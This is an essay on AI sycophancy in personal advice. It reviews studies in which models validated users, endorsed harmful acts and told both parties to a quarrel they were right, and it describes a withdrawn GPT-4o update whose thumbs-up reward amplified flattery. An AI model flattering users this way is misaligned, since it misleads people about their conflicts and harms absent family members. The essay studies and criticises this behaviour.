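People's admissions about themselves are more informative than their claims about the other person's motives, so an assistant should pay more attention to them. In this example, 20 people admit some fault of their own from the start, and 15 of them were in the wrong.

### How often models take the user's side

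In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as protecting a person's self-image too much, which a model can do without agreeing with any false statement. Between March and September 2025, they tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared the models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with human replies.

| Share of replies that | Models | Humans |
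|---|---|---|
| Validated the person's feelings or views | 72% | 22% |
| Avoided direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the person's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

The models were also far more protective than humans when replying to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against every post's author. But the human replies were the top-voted comments, written by people with no friendship to lose, and a friend would probably be gentler. Validation is not always bad advice, either, since a reply can tell someone that their anger is understandable and still tell them to apologise.

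Another test avoids both problems by measuring how often a model sides with whoever is speaking. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the right, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The average was 23% for the four proprietary models and 62% for the seven with downloadable weights.

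Even this result has an innocent explanation in some cases. A story told from the other side may leave out or soften the facts that made its narrator look bad, and a fair reader of that version alone might side with the narrator too. The models' error would then be giving a verdict based on one person's account, which the test encouraged by requiring only a verdict.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because it is the average of the gaps for general advice (48), the Reddit posts (51) and statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature (47). A percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate was zero.

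The figure for harmful acts leaves out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the act. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so models openly endorsed roughly one harmful act in ten. They avoided the question much more often, which may also have left the user thinking the plan was acceptable.

### What agreement does to people

The *Science* paper also reports three experiments on the effects of such replies, with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, people imagined being in a dilemma in which Reddit readers had judged the narrator wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the narrator's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had instructed the model either to take the person's side or not to. Participants then rated from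 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

| Effect of the agreeing reply | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied label (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read one that agreed with them. This is better evidence than the ratings because it records what people wrote, although nobody received the messages.

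The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The missing baseline matters most for the real conflicts, because nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong. Some may have been right to refuse to apologise, and the critical model may have talked them out of it. The experiment shows that a model can change how people see a quarrel in a single conversation, but not which of the two models left them with the more accurate view.

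Participants preferred the model that agreed with them. They rated its replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to return to it. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", and the adviser's agreement had a stronger effect on those who thought it more objective. Someone who knows they are getting sympathy can discount it, but these participants often thought they were getting an outside opinion.

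People trusted the same reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it changed their judgment about as much. A warm, human-like tone also made no significant difference to their judgment. If that is right, an assistant can be kind to the drinker without making the problem worse, as long as it doesn't endorse what they did.

### Why models flatter, and whether they have stopped

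Developers train models partly on people's preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer the flattering one. *ELEPHANT* found that in three datasets of such preferences, 38% of the preferred replies to requests for advice validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but training can magnify it by rewarding the model for satisfying that preference across many thousands of examples.

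In February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to behave like "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise", as The Decoder reported. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so extravagantly that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company's pre-launch checks didn't test for sycophancy.

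Withdrawing the update removed the most obvious flattery, but GPT-4o had flattered users before the update too. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024. In 40% of cases, it told both parties to a conflict that they were not in the wrong.

Anthropic's 2026 study of about 38,000 real requests for personal guidance found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. About a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. The 9% is not comparable with the results in *ELEPHANT* because the study used a different test and a Claude model did the grading.

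Anthropic suggests that pushback partly explains why Claude is more sycophantic in conversations about relationships. Users disputed what Claude wrote in 21% of those conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback has the same effect on every subject, the extra six percentage points would raise the rate of sycophancy by only about half a point, and the rate for relationships is 16 points above the overall average. Unless people push back much harder about their relationships than about their careers, most of that gap must have another cause, perhaps users' one-sided stories.

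Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included the kinds of pushback it had found. To test them, it gave them the start of real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, and had them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot credit the new training data with the improvement, because so much else changes between models.

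One independent test also suggests progress. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, applied the two-sided test from *ELEPHANT* to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and found that it sided with both parties less often. However, researchers often test models through the API, the connection that programmers use, and a model may behave differently in the app that most people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two on the same Reddit conflicts and found different results. Developers should therefore test the product that the drinker uses.

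### Disagreeing without judging

Many people confide in a chatbot because they don't expect it to judge them. If it criticises someone who tells it about their drinking, that person may stop telling it things, and its advice will then get worse. But confiding in it does them little good if it never disagrees with them.

The *Science* experiments give a rough idea of how much criticism discourages people from returning to a model. After discussing a real conflict, people were 0.61 points less willing to return to the critical model than to the agreeing one. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a 13% difference, so the critical model must have averaged about 4.7 on the seven-point scale, which means people were still, on average, more willing than unwilling to go back. The experiments did not measure whether people would have told it less the next time. The researchers had also steered participants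 towards fairly minor conflicts, so someone criticised over a secret addiction might react more strongly.

Addiction counsellors have faced the same problem for decades. Many in the United States once thought they had to confront drinkers to break down their denial. In a 2007 review, William White and William Miller wrote that four decades of research had produced no clinical trial showing that confrontational counselling worked. Miller had an interest in that conclusion because he had developed the main alternative, motivational interviewing. In this method, the counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the client says and draws out the client's own reasons for changing. Reviews generally find that it works modestly better than no treatment and about as well as other treatments.

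In 1993, Miller and two colleagues published a small experiment that compared the styles directly. They offered 42 problem drinkers a check-up on their drinking, and counsellors delivered the results in either a confrontational or an empathetic style, assigned at random. Drinking fell by 57% overall within six weeks. The confrontational style provoked more resistance, and the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65). But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, so the correlation may arise partly because counsellors argue more with clients who are already determined to keep drinking.

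Gerald Patterson and Marion Forgatch came closer to showing cause in 1985, in work with parents of difficult children. They had therapists alternate between periods of teaching and confronting the parents and periods of doing neither. The parents resisted more when the therapists taught and confronted them, and less when the therapists stopped.

Neither study supports a rule against disagreeing. In the 1993 experiment, both groups received unwelcome facts about their drinking, and only the delivery differed. Researchers who code counselling sessions commonly define confrontation broadly, to include correcting a client, arguing, shaming, labelling and moralising. The harm may come mainly from the last three. An assistant can dispute someone's belief about what is normal by telling them that six drinks a night is much more than most people drink. Saying "You're in denial" instead judges the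 person, and they can only accept the judgment or argue with it.

Anthropic gives an example of disputing a claim with evidence the user supplied. A user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but added that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The user could check this by rereading what they had written.

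Motivational interviewing assumes that the counsellor knows what the client should do. That is reasonable with heavy drinking, but not with most quarrels. Miller and his co-author Stephen Rollnick recommend that counsellors stay neutral when a choice properly belongs to the client, such as whether to have a child. An assistant that used the method's questions to lead the drinker towards a reconciliation would be manipulating them, even if gently.

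### A flattering reply, rewritten

Suppose the drinker writes that their sister found out about the drinking and told their partner. The drinker says the sister has always wanted to break the couple up, plans to text her that she will never see the children again, and asks whether that is fair. The left-hand column has a flattering reply.

| Flattering sentence | Problem | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
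| "You have every right to feel betrayed." | It acknowledges the feeling but also accepts that there was a betrayal. | "It must have been a shock to find out that she had told your partner." |
| "She did this because she can't respect your relationship." | It states the sister's motive as a fact. | "I can't tell why she did it. She may have wanted to hurt you, or she may have been frightened for you. Has she said?" |
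| "It's healthy to cut off people like that." | It judges the sister and ignores the children. | "I don't think the message is fair to your children, who would lose their aunt over this." |
| "Your text sets a clear boundary." | It praises a threat that will be hard to take back. | "I'd wait before sending it. You could tell her that you're angry and had wanted to tell your partner yourself. I can help you write that." |

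The better reply is direct, because vagueness is another way to avoid giving an unwelcome opinion. It disagrees about the sister's motive and the threat without criticising the drinker for drinking or being angry. It also considers the absent people. In the *Science* study, agreeing replies mentioned the other person and their point of view significantly less often than critical ones, so a developer can easily check a model's replies for this omission.

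The drinker can get a more independent opinion by describing the quarrel as if it had happened to two strangers, though that account can be just as one-sided. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the Reddit posts in the third person, GPT-4o still validated the narrator more than humans did, but the gap fell from 76 percentage points to 32. The share of cases in which it sided with both parties fell only from 40% to 35%.

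Telling a model to flatter less is unreliable. Cheng and colleagues added an instruction to be less validating or less indirect when appropriate, but the models tended to apply it either to every reply or to none. An assistant that challenges everything is no more useful than one that agrees with everything, because the user learns nothing about their plan from either.

A habit of asking users to consider the other side can also do harm. Someone whose partner hits them may already have spent years considering the partner's point of view. The assistant doesn't need the partner's account before helping the user get to safety, because safety advice is sound even if part of the user's story is wrong. It can help without judging the partner's character.

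### Autonomy and the strength of a challenge

An adult who asks for help with a text message to their sister has not asked for an opinion on their family. They may know things about her that they haven't told the model, and they will have to live with the consequences of the message. A company that trains a model to challenge such people could be accused of paternalism, which means overriding someone's choices for their own good.

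An adviser can disagree with a user without overriding the user's choice. John Stuart Mill, the classic opponent of paternalism, held that concern for a man's own good was a reason for "remonstrating with him", reasoning with him or entreating him, but not for compelling him. Flattery can also undermine autonomy. Someone who breaks off contact with another person because a flattering adviser seemed neutral and confirmed their suspicions has chosen freely, but on the basis of a false impression.

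Mill, however, was thinking of one person arguing with another. A single model may discuss family quarrels with millions of people, and a slight preference for reconciliation, or for cutting people off, would push many families in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms. What looks like a healthy boundary in one culture can be a serious offence in another. Assistants should therefore disagree more readily about facts and consequences than about values.

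Five considerations should determine how strongly an assistant challenges someone.

| Consideration | Reason to say little | Reason to say more |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The drinker is annoyed about a birthday present | The drinker may lose contact with their sister |
| Reversibility | The drinker is venting or drafting | The drinker is about to send the message |
| Harm to absent people | Only the drinker would suffer | The children would lose their aunt |
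| Confidence | The dispute is about the sister's motives | The drinker has contradicted something they wrote earlier |
| Whether they asked | They want help with spelling | They ask whether they are being fair |

An assistant's confidence should affect how it challenges a user more than whether it does. If the stakes are high but the assistant knows little, it should ask a question. When it has good evidence, such as a drinker's earlier account of a night when their sister helped them, it should state its disagreement plainly. It should not interrupt over something trivial just because it is certain, for example by correcting the year of a family trip to Spain when the user only wants a text message proofread.

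Harm to other people can justify challenging a user unprompted. If a user asking for help with the wording of a text message mentions that they drove the children home after several drinks, the assistant should raise it, because the children cannot speak up in the conversation. When a plan endangers only the user, the assistant should defer more to the user's judgment, although an emergency can change that.

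When the choice is the drinker's, the assistant should usually state its objection once. If the drinker understands the objection and still wants to send an angry but lawful message, the assistant can help them write it clearly. Repeating the objection in every reply would pressure them without giving them a new reason to reconsider. But if they disagree without offering a new fact or argument, the assistant shouldn't pretend to have changed its mind. It can say that it still disagrees and carry on helping.

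Some people want only comfort. If a drinker writes late at night that they can't bear to be told what to do, the assistant should offer sympathy, which it can do without saying anything false about their sister. Her side of the story can wait until the next day, unless the drinker is about to act.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published rules that are relevant to the quarrel. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the document's five values include human agency, which means helping people think and decide for themselves, and care, which extends to anyone the model's work affects, including the sister and the children.

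Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes the passage from the spec that comes closest to the drinker's situation. The passage warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its abilities, while one that privately decides what someone really wants risks paternalism. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

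Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, bases a similar position on honesty. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and should not tell even the white lies that many people consider polite. It also says Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice.

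| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Principles and rules of action, ranked by who may override them | Character and judgment, with a few firm rules |
| Reason to challenge | The user might choose differently with more information or time to think | Honesty, and care for the user's long-term wellbeing |
| Limit on challenging | The model must not substitute its judgment for the user's | Claude should respect choices that are the user's to make |

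Under both documents, the assistant would warn the drinker about the text and then leave the decision to them. The outcomes could differ if the drinker replied, "Just tell me I'm right." The Model Spec lets users explicitly override principles that OpenAI classes as user-level, so the result would depend on whether the relevant principle is one of them. The constitution treats honesty as close to absolute, so Claude could offer comfort or play an agreed role, but could not sincerely say the drinker was right if it had no grounds to think so. That is the better rule for someone with no one else to confide in, because they have no way to tell later whether the assistant agreed because they were right or because they told it to.

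Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for removing passages about kindness and loving humanity along with its style guidance, arguing that these are not matters of style. Research on counselling gives that complaint some support, because how a counsellor delivers unwelcome facts affects how much people resist them. A more serious criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to help the model with difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of them, since few people would object to being advised to wait. The quarrel is harder because the sister may have meant to break up the relationship.

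Developers could test such cases without deciding who was right. They could write the same quarrel twice, once as the drinker would tell it and once as the sister would, and compare the assistant's advice. The two replies can differ, since each person knows different things and has different choices to make, but the assistant should not tell both people that they are the injured party.
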